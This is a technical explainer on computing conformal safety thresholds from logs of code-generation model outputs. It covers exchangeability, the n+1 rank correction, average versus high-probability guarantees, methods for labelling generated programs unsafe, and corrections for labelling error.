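# Setting conformal safety thresholds for code-generation models from recent logs

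## What is a conformal safety threshold, and how would an audit use one?

A conformal safety threshold is a limit computed from past measurements of how safe a model's outputs were, set so that a new measurement will exceed it with only a small, chosen probability. The statistical method behind it is conformal prediction. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of the method in 1998, and machine learning researchers now use it mostly to put margins of error around a model's predictions. It works for small samples as well as large ones, and the user does not need to know the distribution of the observations. Zhang and Kang proposed computing a conformal safety threshold from the recent records of deployed language models, including models that write code, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, an AAAI 2026 workshop paper.

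Suppose a company's developers used a coding model to write several thousand programs last month. An auditor draws 99 of them at random, runs each in a sandbox (an isolated environment where a program can do no damage) and records its peak memory use, because a program that exhausts the memory can crash the server it runs on. The company wants to make a defensible claim to a customer or a regulator about next month's programs. Basing that claim on last month's figures requires an assumption about how the two months are related, and conformal prediction is appealing because it assumes fairly little.

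The auditor works from a log with n labelled entries, here 99. Each entry gets a calibration score, which is higher when the output is worse. The score can be graded, such as peak memory, or it can be the cruder safety label, which is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one. The auditor also chooses α, the tolerated level of bad outcomes, say 0.05. The conformal threshold is the calibration score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A new score exceeds this threshold with probability at most α, provided it is exchangeable with the scores in the log.

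### Exchangeability

Random quantities are exchangeable when reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. For example, an auditor could write 99 scores from the log and one from next month on slips of paper and shuffle them. If the scores are exchangeable, every slip is equally likely to hold next month's score, even after someone reads the numbers.

Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable quantities need not be independent. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a small example that can be applied to a pair of safety labels. Suppose both labels are 0 with probability 1/8, both are 1 with probability 1/8, and each mixed pair (0 then 1, or 1 then 0) has probability 3/8. Swapping the labels changes none of these probabilities, so the pair is exchangeable. But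 the labels are dependent, because when the first is 1, the probability that the second is 0 rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Drawing without replacement from a finite batch produces the same sort of dependence.

Logs are more likely to show dependence in the other direction. Suppose the provider serves one of two versions of the model throughout both months, and nobody outside knows which. The scores are independent given the version, but they are dependent to an outsider, because a few high scores make it more likely that the worse version is in use and that more high scores will follow. The scores are still exchangeable, since their order carries no information. This follows from a general fact in the textbook, that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable.

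Exchangeability requires every score, including the new one, to have the same distribution, so a model update between the log and next month can break it.

### From the log to the threshold

The version of the method that suits an audit is split conformal prediction. The name comes from keeping the data that shape the score apart from the data that set the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out a recipe in four steps, which for the audit become:

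1. Choose a score that is higher for worse outputs, and fix it before looking at the log.
2. Compute the score of each of the n logged outputs.
3. Sort the scores and take the one of rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
4. Compare new outputs with the threshold.

In the usual application, the fourth step predicts an unknown answer. In image classification, for example, the method returns the set of all candidate answers whose scores would not exceed the threshold, such as "fox squirrel or grey fox". An auditor already has the finished program and does not need to predict an answer, so they can apply the threshold to the program directly.

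The first step is easy to violate. If the score comes from a trained component, such as a classifier of risky code, the developers must train it on data outside the log. Trying several scores on the log and keeping the best-looking one also violates the step. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a related exercise in which someone loses the guarantee by keeping whichever of two fitted models has the lower error on the calibration data. An auditor who tries five measures of memory use and reports the most flattering threshold also loses the guarantee.

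The proof starts by ranking the new score together with the n logged scores, from smallest to largest, assuming for now that no two are equal. By exchangeability, the new score has probability 1/(n+1) of holding each rank. It is at or below the k-th smallest logged score exactly when fewer than k logged scores are below it, which means its rank is at most k. The probability of that is k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1−α, and the rounding adds at most 1/(n+1). The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score.

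Ties don't weaken the guarantee, because they can only lower the probability that the new score exceeds the threshold, but they can make the threshold more cautious than α requires. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this extra caution is at most the probability that the new score equals some logged score, on top of the 1/(n+1) from rounding. That probability is small for memory measured in bytes but close to 1 for safety labels, which take only two values.

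The formula uses n+1 because the new score is ranked together with the n logged scores. With 20 logged programs and α = 0.05, the rank is ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, and a new score stays at or below the 20th smallest logged score with probability 20/21, or 95.2 per cent. Using the value that a share 1−α of the log does not exceed would set the threshold at the 19th smallest score, and the probability would be 19/21, or 90.5 per cent, which is below the promised 95. The rule is equivalent to counting the new score as an exceedance in advance and choosing the smallest threshold at which the number of logged scores above it, plus one, is at most α(n+1).

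This also sets a minimum log size. With 18 entries, the advance exceedance is already 1/19, which is more than 0.05, so no finite threshold exists at α = 0.05. The log needs at least 19 entries at α = 0.05 and at least 999 at α = 0.001.

### Ninety-nine programs scored by peak memory

With 99 programs and α = 0.05, (n+1)(1−α) is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest peak. Suppose it is 1.8 gigabytes, which four of the logged programs exceeded. If the next program is exchangeable with the logged ones and there are no ties, it has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.8 gigabytes, because it does so only when its peak ranks 96th to 100th from the smallest among all 100 programs.

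The company can report that figure, or it can have the sandbox hold any program that reaches 1.8 gigabytes for human review and plan to review about one program in twenty. The same ranks also give each program a conformal p-value, a finer measure equal to one plus the number of logged scores at least as high as the new one, all divided by n+1. A program that peaks at 2.6 gigabytes, with only two logged programs at or above it, has a p-value of 3/100. A program exchangeable with the logged ones would have a p-value that low at most 3 per cent of the time. The textbook treats this as a test of whether the new observation is an outlier, and comparing the p-value with α gives the same result as comparing the score with the threshold.

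None of this shows that 1.8 gigabytes is a safe amount of memory. The threshold is only as meaningful as the score it is based on. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even when the scores are random noise, though the results are then useless. Scoring programs by the length of their file names, for example, would give a valid threshold that doesn't help an auditor judge safety.

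The 5 per cent is also an average over kinds of program. Suppose one request in twenty is for video processing, and every video program exceeds the threshold while no other program does. The overall rate is still the promised 5 per cent. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same problem for two groups of people, and the remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each group from that group's entries. Each kind of program then needs at least 19 logged entries at α = 0.05, and a log of 99 may well contain too few of the rarer kinds.

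### Average and high-probability guarantees

The rank argument's guarantee is an average over both the random draw of the log and the random draw of the next output. If many companies each drew their own log of 99 programs, computed a threshold and checked one more program, about 5 per cent of them would find that the program exceeded their threshold. But an auditor has only one log and uses the same threshold for weeks. With that log fixed, the long-run share of future programs that exceed the threshold may be higher or lower than 5 per cent.

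If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, we can calculate exactly how the share of future programs scoring at or below the threshold varies. Each score's percentile in that distribution, written as a number between 0 and 1, is then a uniform random number. The share of future programs at or below the threshold is the k-th smallest of n such numbers, so it follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for values between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates credit Vovk with introducing this result. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives it by treating split conformal prediction as a conditional version of a classical tolerance method that the statistician Samuel Wilks developed in the early 1940s.

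For a log of 99 programs, the long-run share of programs at or below the threshold follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution. The share above the threshold therefore averages 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. It exceeds 5 per cent whenever at most four of the 99 logged programs come from the worst 5 per cent of all programs, which has a binomial probability of about 44 per cent. About one log in forty produces a threshold that more than 10 per cent of future programs will exceed.

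A high-probability guarantee rules this out for all but a small fraction δ of the logs that the auditor could have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain one by running the same procedure at a stricter level than α, using the Beta distribution to choose a level at which the probability of coverage below 1 − α is at most δ. For 99 programs with α and δ both 0.05, this moves the threshold from the 95th smallest score to the 98th. The probability of falling short is about 4 per cent with the 98th score, but about 12 per cent with the 97th. The auditor therefore quotes the second-highest peak in the log, which might be 3 gigabytes, compared with 1.8 under the average guarantee. The log must also be longer. Even with the highest logged score as the threshold, 95 per cent confidence requires 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05, where n is the number of entries. The log therefore needs at least 59 entries,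 compared with 19 for the average guarantee.

| 99 logged programs, α = 0.05 | Average guarantee | High-probability guarantee, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 95th smallest score | 98th smallest score |
| Share of possible logs whose threshold more than 5% of future programs exceed | about 44% | about 4% |
| Smallest log with a finite threshold | 19 | 59 |
| Assumption | exchangeable scores | independent scores from one distribution |

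The gap between the two guarantees narrows in proportion to 1/√n as the log grows. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. With a log of that size and α = 0.1, between 88 and 92 per cent of future scores typically fall at or below the threshold.

A month of programs is a finite batch, which also adds some noise. Marques (2023) derives the exact distribution of the share of such a batch that stays within the threshold, in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. If the threshold from the 99 programs is applied to 1,000 programs next month, the expected number above it is 50, with a standard deviation of about 23. The standard deviation would be about 7 if the true rate were known to be 5 per cent, so most of the uncertainty comes from having a short log. A month with 80 exceedances would therefore not be very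 surprising, and it would not prove that the model had got worse.

The last row of the table matters for later results. Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee and for Marques's result, whose distribution is over logs and batches together, but not for a statement about the log in hand. Suppose an auditor has a fixed batch of 100 programs with different scores and draws 99 of them at random as the log. The 100 scores in their random order are exchangeable, but the log determines which program is left and therefore whether its score exceeds the threshold. It does so for 5 per cent of the possible logs, so the average guarantee holds exactly. Given any particular log, however, the chance of an exceedance is either 0 or 1, however large the batch. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore switch from exchangeable to independent data when they turn to high-probability guarantees.

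### The proposal of Zhang and Kang

Zhang and Kang start from a risk function r, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of input x and output y of a language model. A value of 1 means the output is unsafe or erroneous, such as code with a vulnerability, and 0 means it is safe. They call the average of r over the model's inputs and outputs the true generation risk. When r takes only the values 0 and 1, this average is the unsafe rate, the long-run share of outputs that are unsafe.

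They offer three ways to certify such a risk. The first uses classical inequalities for independent samples, and they recommend it for offline tests before release. The second keeps a sliding window of recent outcomes, for settings where each interaction depends on earlier ones. The third is split conformal prediction, which they recommend for auditing a deployed model. The calibration scores are the risks themselves, sᵢ = r(xᵢ, yᵢ), and the auditor can take them from benchmark samples or from recent logs of the model's behaviour. For code generation, they write that sᵢ "may represent the binary safety outcome of executed programs". For dialogue systems, it may record whether the model committed a violation in each turn.

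From n such scores they compute a quantile, their equation 7:

q = inf { t ∈ [0, 1] : (1/n) Σ I[sᵢ ≤ t] ≥ 1 − α }

Here I[sᵢ ≤ t] is 1 if the score is at most t and 0 otherwise, and "inf" picks out the smallest t that meets the condition. In words, q is the lowest risk level that at least a share 1−α of the logged outputs did not exceed. The formula leaves out the n+1 correction. In their experiments, with 200 calibration samples and α = 0.05, it selects the 190th smallest score where the corrected rank is 191. They call q the conformal risk certificate, and their equation 9 states the guarantee:

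Pr( r(xₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁) ≤ q ) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee holds on average and applies to the risk score of the next output. Zhang and Kang's stated goal, in their equation 4, is instead a bound that lies above the true generation risk with probability at least 1−δ. The two statements differ in both the type of guarantee and the quantity they bound. The difference is large when the scores are safety labels, because q can then only be 0 or 1.

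They write that the method yields "interpretable and data-adaptive safety thresholds for real-world use" but "assumes exchangeability between past and future samples". Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that a shift in the distribution at test time voids guarantees of this type. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a paper on specialist language models that keep learning after deployment, gives the same assumption as the reason offline conformal methods do not suit such models.

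## How is a generated program labelled safe or unsafe?

Zhang and Kang's code-generation audit relies on a safety label for each logged program. Coding agents keep detailed logs, but these don't include safety labels, so an auditor has to add them. The labelling method can change the measured unsafe rate severalfold.

### What a coding agent's log records

OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs its coding agent Codex internally and lists the events that Codex can export. They include user prompts, decisions to approve or refuse an action, tool results, and network requests that a proxy allowed or denied. Many of these events come from the controls around the agent. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. Administrators can let routine commands run freely and block dangerous ones. When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, it asks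 the user or a second AI agent for approval. The second agent can approve low-risk requests on its own. Anthropic's *Monitoring* guide describes a similar export of tool activity for Claude Code, the agent that Zhang and Kang tested on programming problems.

Codex's default settings may not keep enough for an audit. According to *Codex CLI Observability* (2026), a third-party guide, Codex leaves out the text of prompts by default, and the event for a tool result holds only an excerpt of the output. OpenAI's sample configuration turns prompt logging on, and Elastic, a maker of log-analysis software, documents a separate Codex log for business customers that covers both prompts and responses. To rerun a program, an auditor also needs the complete code and the files it relied on, so the company should arrange to store them before the audit period begins.

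Recorded approvals and denials are poor substitutes for safety labels. A denied network request may be a harmless attempt to download a package from an unfamiliar site, and an approved command may still do damage. OpenAI comes closer to labelling by using an AI agent that reads the logs and helps its security team separate expected behaviour and benign mistakes from activity that needs escalation. But that review begins when a security tool raises an alert, so it leaves out programs that raised none. Programs that the controls blocked also have no outcome to label.

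### Choosing a rule

To label a program by execution, the auditor runs it in a sandbox, records what it does (errors, file writes, network connections) and applies a rule written in advance. Zhang and Kang did this for 1,200 problems from HumanEval and MBPP, two public collections of short programming exercises. They labelled a program unsafe if it failed to compile, raised an exception or called a disallowed API, such as a function that writes to the file system. They labelled 14.2 per cent of the programs unsafe.

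The rule mixes faulty code with dangerous code. A program with a misspelt variable name raises an exception and gets a 1, although it harms nobody. A program that writes a report to disk also gets a 1, even if the user asked for the report. A program that stores passwords with a fast, unsalted hash runs normally and gets a 0, although such a hash makes stolen passwords easier to recover. Zhang and Kang give no breakdown of the 14.2 per cent, so a reader can't tell how much of it was dangerous.

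An experiment by Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, gives an idea of how much the rule matters. They built 145 tasks from publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. In each task, they removed the vulnerable piece of code and asked a model to rewrite it from a description that named no attack or defence. They then built the program, ran functional tests to check that it did its job, and attacked it with an exploit that worked on the original code. Six models attempted every task three times. When the models saw only the file they had to complete, the 2,610 attempts had these unsafe rates under four possible rules:

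| A program is unsafe if it... | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| does not build or fails a functional test | 43.1% |
| passes the functional tests but the exploit succeeds | 44.3% |
| meets either of the conditions above | 87.4% |
| falls to the exploit, counting only programs that pass the functional tests | 77.9% |

The tasks come from code that developers once got wrong, so all four rates are probably much higher than they would be in an ordinary log.

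The choice of labelling rule can also reverse a comparison. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) passed a security tool's warnings to a model while it wrote web applications. The share of applications that the researchers' attacks could exploit fell from 32.1 to 22.2 per cent, but the share that both worked and resisted attack also fell, from 38.9 to 28.6 per cent. The most common warning concerned a network setting that the task required, and when the model followed it, neither users nor attackers could reach the application.

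An auditor can avoid much of this confusion by recording crashes, forbidden actions and vulnerabilities separately, and by stating which programs each rate covers. A joint test of correctness and security is useful for deciding whether to accept a program, but a single label doesn't show which of the two failed.

### Security tests

A security test runs the program and checks for a particular harmful effect, such as a memory error or an action the user had no permission to take. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, describes a test result as a property of the code and a code-scanning tool's label as a property of the tool. That is a fair reason to prefer tests, although a test covers only the attacks its writer thought of.

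Yu and colleagues checked their tests unusually carefully. In all 145 tasks, the exploit succeeded against the vulnerable version and failed against the patched one, and a program that refused every request failed the functional tests. A reviewer also wrote a different secure solution before seeing the official patch, and it passed the tests in 143 tasks. The tests still missed some unsafe programs. The team wrote three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, and these succeeded against 7.3 per cent of the programs that had resisted the original.

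BaxBench, a set of web-application tasks, also has thin coverage, with only one to four security tests per scenario, according to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026). The same paper reports two tasks in another benchmark, DualGauge, where a model judging the code by reading it marked every security test as passed, even though the code did not run.

Tests can also fail safe programs. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, assembled 899 tasks with security tests and found that some tests enforce limits that aren't in the prompt. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) reports that tests for resource exhaustion are often spurious, because the task doesn't specify how the program should handle large volumes.

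The bigger obstacle for an audit is that deployed programs don't come with security tests. As Rahman and colleagues point out, someone who already knows the vulnerability has to write the tests for each task. *AutoBaxBuilder* uses language models to write the exploits, and a manual audit of 71 of them found only one unsound. But those exploits were for 28 benchmark scenarios with clear specifications, and users' requests are often vaguer. For now, an auditor can probably get good tests for only a sample of the log.

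### Static analysers

A static analyser reads code without running it and looks for patterns that suggest a weakness. Semgrep, for example, compares the code with a library of rules. Analysers use so little compute that they can label a whole log, but their labels often differ from those from tests or expert review.

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers inspected 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks. Each task targeted one type of weakness, and the reviewers found it in 39 per cent of the programs. Semgrep flagged a similar share, 40 per cent, but only 52 per cent of its flags were correct, and it caught only 54 per cent of the vulnerable programs. The two shares were close because Semgrep missed roughly 200 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged roughly 200 secure ones.

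The table below compares this result with others. Some of the false-flag rates are calculated from published precision and recall.

| Programs | Analysers | Compared with | Unsafe programs missed | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari, 1,080 programs | Semgrep | human review | 46% | about 32% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, 1,080 programs | CodeQL | human review | 66% | about 11% |
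| Yu and colleagues, 28,984 working programs | CodeQL and Joern | exploits | 40% | 27% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 38,774 working programs | four analysers | security tests | 85% | 12% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, working programs from the SecEvalPlus benchmark | Semgrep and Bandit | security tests | 94–96% | 2–8% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, working programs from the RiskyPy benchmark | Semgrep and Bandit | a model judge | 6–20% | 70–86% |

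Analysers miss so much partly because many weaknesses are omissions, such as a missing permission check, and these often leave no pattern to match. They raise false alarms because their rules ignore what the task requires. For example, the application in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment needed a network setting that accepts connections from outside its container, and Semgrep has a rule against that setting.

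The last two rows show how much these error rates depend on the tasks. The analysers and the three code-writing models were the same in both, but RiskyPy includes only tasks on which an analyser had flagged a model's solution, while many weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no recognisable pattern. *SecDrift* (2026) found similar variation between types of weakness. It reports a manual check of 90 programs from six categories in which an analyser had detected nothing. In one category, 14 of 15 programs contained cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in another user's browser. In another, 7 of 15 had weak cryptography. In two others, all 30 programs were secure. An analyser's error rates can therefore change when users start asking for different kinds of program.

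Some of the apparent false flags may also be correct. Yu and colleagues note that a flagged program might contain a vulnerability that their exploit didn't trigger. When they ran the analysers on the original vulnerable and patched code, where they knew the correct labels, the analysers missed 17 per cent of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13 per cent of the patched ones.

### Language models as judges

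A language model can also read a program and judge whether it is safe. This is more flexible than matching rules, but the evidence is mixed. Rahman and colleagues compared several methods on 3,506 working programs, with each method set to wrongly flag 12 per cent of the secure ones. The analysers caught 18 per cent of the insecure programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, caught 21 per cent. Some tests check limits that the prompt doesn't state, which makes these figures look worse, because a judge that reads only the prompt and the code cannot know about those limits.

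*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found higher rates of false alarms, between 15 and 46 per cent for frontier models. Two of the models labelled 103 of 150 samples vulnerable. The paper argues for specialised security models, so its choice of tests deserves some scrutiny. By contrast, *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) reports a model judge with 99.1 per cent precision and 97.2 per cent recall. That judge had to decide whether a candidate exploit triggered a real bug, a narrower question than whether a program is free of vulnerabilities.

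Lunghi and colleagues compared a GPT-5.1 judge with two software engineering experts on 50 programs. The judge agreed with one expert on 74 per cent of them and with the other on 72 per cent. The experts agreed with each other on only 66 per cent, so it's hard to tell how many of the judge's disagreements were mistakes.

Models tend to be overconfident about their own code, which is a problem for the cheapest labelling method, asking the model whether the program it wrote is safe. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next on 100 security-critical tasks. The models wrote 36,000 programs in total and estimated the probability that each was secure. Only 5 to 17 per cent of the programs were secure, depending on the model and its settings. For GPT-4o-mini, 34 per cent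 of programs were insecure despite a stated probability of at least 0.8. The share was about 18 per cent for Gemini and 38 per cent for Qwen. On 125 tasks fixing vulnerabilities in real code repositories, it was between 70 and 83 per cent.

These numbers probably overstate the problem. The researchers asked each model to assume that its program passed the functional tests, but then counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. A broken program with no vulnerability could therefore count as overconfidence. When the researchers removed the broken programs from the self-contained tasks, the models' estimates became more accurate. Stronger models may also assess themselves better than these three did.

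Rahman and colleagues used a different measure of confidence, the probability that a model assigned to each piece of code as it wrote it. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure program, the model's confidence was lower for the insecure one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Checking whether several versions of a program disagree doesn't help much either, because for 86 per cent of the insecure programs that worked, the same model's other attempts at the task were all insecure too. A model's confidence might still be useful as a risk score, but an auditor needs labels from another source to check it.

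### What label errors do to an audit

Let the sensitivity Se be the probability that a labelling method flags an unsafe program, and the specificity Sp the probability that it leaves a safe program unflagged. If the true unsafe rate is p, the expected share of flagged programs is

observed rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term covers unsafe programs that the method catches, and the second covers safe programs that it flags by mistake.

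Suppose an analyser flags nine of 200 logged programs, or 4.5 per cent. If it misses 40 per cent of unsafe programs and never flags a safe one, then Se is 0.6 and Sp is 1, and the estimated unsafe rate is 4.5/0.6 = 7.5 per cent. That is 15 programs instead of nine. False flags push the estimate the other way. If the analyser also flags 2 per cent of safe programs, the estimate drops to 4.3 per cent. In general,

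p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to labels from language models.

The correction works badly when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. For Semgrep in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, the denominator is about 0.22, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by about 4.5 points. For the analysers in Rahman and colleagues' study, it is only 0.03. Those analysers would flag 12 per cent of working programs if none were unsafe and 15 per cent if all were, so their flag rate is almost useless for estimating p.

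Published error rates may also be wrong for a particular log. Yu and colleagues' analysers flagged 27 per cent of the programs that resisted attack. An analyser with that error rate would flag about 54 of 200 programs even if all were safe, so one that flags only nine must have a very different error rate on that log.

Conformal prediction doesn't correct these errors. If the same analyser labels the log and next month's programs, its flags can be exchangeable, and if they are, the guarantee holds for next month's flags. To say anything about next month's unsafe programs, the auditor also needs to know how often the flags are wrong.

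### Checking a random subsample by hand

An auditor can estimate Se and Sp by drawing a random subsample of the log and having experts label each program in it without seeing the analyser's verdict. Se is then the share of unsafe programs in the subsample that the analyser flagged, and Sp is the share of safe ones that it did not flag. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) assumes that the checked examples are representative within each class, so textbook examples of vulnerable code would be unsuitable. The paper also shows that running the automated labeller on more programs can't remove the uncertainty from a small hand-checked sample.

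The main difficulty is that unsafe programs may be rare. If 7.5 per cent of programs are unsafe, a random subsample of 60 contains only about four or five, too few for a good estimate of Se. Sampling flagged and unflagged programs separately is often better. *SecDrift* points out that checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not misses.

Suppose the experts confirm all nine flags in the log of 200, then check a random sample of 60 of the 191 unflagged programs and find two that are unsafe. At that rate, we'd expect about 6.4 unsafe programs among the 191, which gives 15.4 in total, or 7.7 per cent of the log. This estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only two unsafe programs. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the number of unsafe programs among the 191 runs from 2 to 19, so the unsafe share of the log could be from 5.5 to 14 per cent. Checking the other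 131 programs would remove this uncertainty, and may be worth the effort for a log this short.

For longer logs, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate the hand-labelling to shorten it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers PPI++, which starts from the unsafe rate in the hand-checked subsample and adjusts it based on the difference between the automated flag rates in the subsample and the whole log. PPI++ needs new hand labels for each audited model, whereas an auditor can in principle reuse Se and Sp for another model if the labeller makes errors at the same rates on that model's code. The contrast between SecEvalPlus and RiskyPy suggests checking first whether the error rates match.

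Experts make mistakes too, and they can disagree about what counts as unsafe. Of the 50 programs in Lunghi and colleagues' comparison, one expert labelled 20 insecure (40 per cent) and the other 33 (66 per cent). Both used the same broad definition, that a secure program contains no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness in each program and agreed almost perfectly, but their labels don't cover any other weaknesses. To get both consistency and coverage, an auditor could give the experts a list of specific weaknesses to look for, and report the list with the unsafe rate.

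## What threshold do you get when every score is 0 or 1?

Once every logged program has a safety label, an auditor can use the labels as scores in the conformal formula (0 for safe, 1 for unsafe), as Zhang and Kang suggest. The threshold is then one of the logged scores, so it is 0 or 1, unless the log is too short, in which case the formula gives an infinite threshold. If the threshold is 0, only an unsafe program can exceed it, so the guarantee limits the probability that the next program is unsafe. If the threshold is 1 or infinite, the guarantee is uninformative because no score can exceed the threshold.

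### From a threshold to a count

Let k be the number of unsafe outputs in a log of n. Sorted from the smallest, the scores are n − k zeros followed by k ones. The threshold is the score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so it is 0 exactly when that rank falls among the zeros:

⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ ≤ n − k

The right-hand side is a whole number, so we can drop the rounding. Rearranging then gives

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

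When every score is 0 or 1, the threshold reduces to a pass/fail test on the number of unsafe outputs in the log. The auditor adds one imaginary unsafe output to the log, and the log passes if the unsafe share is still at most α.

With 200 programs and α = 0.05, α(n+1) is 10.05, so k + 1 can be at most 10 and the log passes if it has nine or fewer unsafe programs. A log with ten also passes under Zhang and Kang's formula, which lacks the n+1 correction.

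The missing correction matters more for short logs. Without it, a log of ten safe programs passes at any α, even 0.001. But if outputs are independent and one in eleven is unsafe, the chance of drawing ten safe programs and then an unsafe one is 3.5 per cent, which is 35 times the 0.1 per cent limit that α = 0.001 is supposed to guarantee.

A log of 200 programs passes with nine unsafe programs and fails with ten, so a single disputed label can change the result. The log would pass based on the analyser's count of nine, but should fail based on the experts' estimate of about 15.

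The verdict is also the same for logs with no unsafe programs and with nine, and for logs with ten and with 150. Reporting (k+1)/(n+1) alongside the verdict distinguishes these logs. This is the conformal p-value of an unsafe next output and the smallest α at which the log would pass. It is 0.5 per cent for a log of 200 with no unsafe programs and just under 5 per cent for one with nine. The auditor still has to fix α before counting, because every log passes at some α. For example, choosing α = 0.065 after finding 12 unsafe programs guarantees a pass, so the result is not a test.

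Ordinary classification has the same problem if the score only records whether the model's answer is right (0) or wrong (1). *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2023) works through this case. The model's own answer scores 0 and every other candidate label scores 1, so the method returns either that single answer or every possible label.

Scores with more than two values can have a milder form of the problem. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) applied conformal prediction to a metric for language-model outputs. In one dataset, many conformal scores were close to 0.5. In most tests, the prediction sets covered the truth more often than intended and were wider than they needed to be. The paper suggests that the lack of spread in the scores may be the reason.

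### The smallest usable log

A log of n entries can pass only if α is at least 1/(n+1), and a log of the minimum size for a given α passes only if it contains no unsafe outputs. The table shows the largest number of unsafe outputs a log can contain and still pass.

| Logged outputs | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 0 | cannot pass |
| 200 | 9 | 1 | cannot pass |
| 1,000 | 49 | 9 | 0 |
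| 5,000 | 249 | 49 | 4 |

At α = 0.001, the auditor needs 999 entries with none unsafe, or 1,999 with at most one. A model with an unsafe rate within α can easily fail this test. If outputs are independent and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, a log of 999 contains no unsafe output only 37 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of passing with 999 entries, the model's unsafe rate would have to be about one in 9,500.

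At the other extreme, a model with the 14.2 per cent unsafe rate that Zhang and Kang measured would average about 28 unsafe programs in a log of 200, so its threshold at α = 0.05 would almost certainly be 1. This is hard to reconcile with their reported conformal bound of 0.154.

### What a pass means

It is tempting to read a pass at α = 0.05 as "the next program has at most a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe". The guarantee does not say this. It limits the probability that the next score exceeds the threshold, and, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note in a proof that uses 0/1 scores, this requires the new score to be 1 and the threshold to be 0 together. For the audit, that gives

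Pr(the log passes and the next output is unsafe) ≤ α

This is the joint probability that the log passes and the output is unsafe, calculated before anyone has seen the log. Readers may mistake it for the conditional probability of an unsafe output given that the log has passed. That conditional probability is the joint probability divided by the probability of a pass, so it can be much larger when a pass is unlikely.

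Suppose 6 per cent of a model's outputs are unsafe and the outputs are independent. The number of unsafe programs in a log of 200 then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 12, and the probability of nine or fewer is

Σ C(200, j) × 0.06ʲ × 0.94²⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to 9, which is 0.234

The log passes 23.4 per cent of the time. The next program is unsafe 6 per cent of the time whether or not the log passes, because the outputs are independent and the unsafe rate is fixed. The probability that the log passes and the next program is unsafe is therefore 0.06 × 0.234, or 1.4 per cent, which is below 5 per cent.

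If a regulator audited 1,000 such models, each with its own log of 200, about 234 would pass, and about 14 of those would produce an unsafe program next. Fourteen out of 1,000 satisfies the guarantee. But a customer sees only the certified models, and the rate among those is 14 out of 234, or 6 per cent.

| True unsafe rate | Log of 200 passes | Log passes and next program is unsafe | Next program is unsafe, given a pass |
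|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 4% | 71.9% | 2.9% | 4% |
| 5% | 45.5% | 2.3% | 5% |
| 6% | 23.4% | 1.4% | 6% |
| 8% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 8% |

The joint probability never gets much above 3 per cent in this setting, because good models rarely produce an unsafe program and bad ones rarely pass. The third column is therefore a poor measure of safety. For example, it is lower for the model with an 8 per cent unsafe rate than for the one with a 2 per cent rate.

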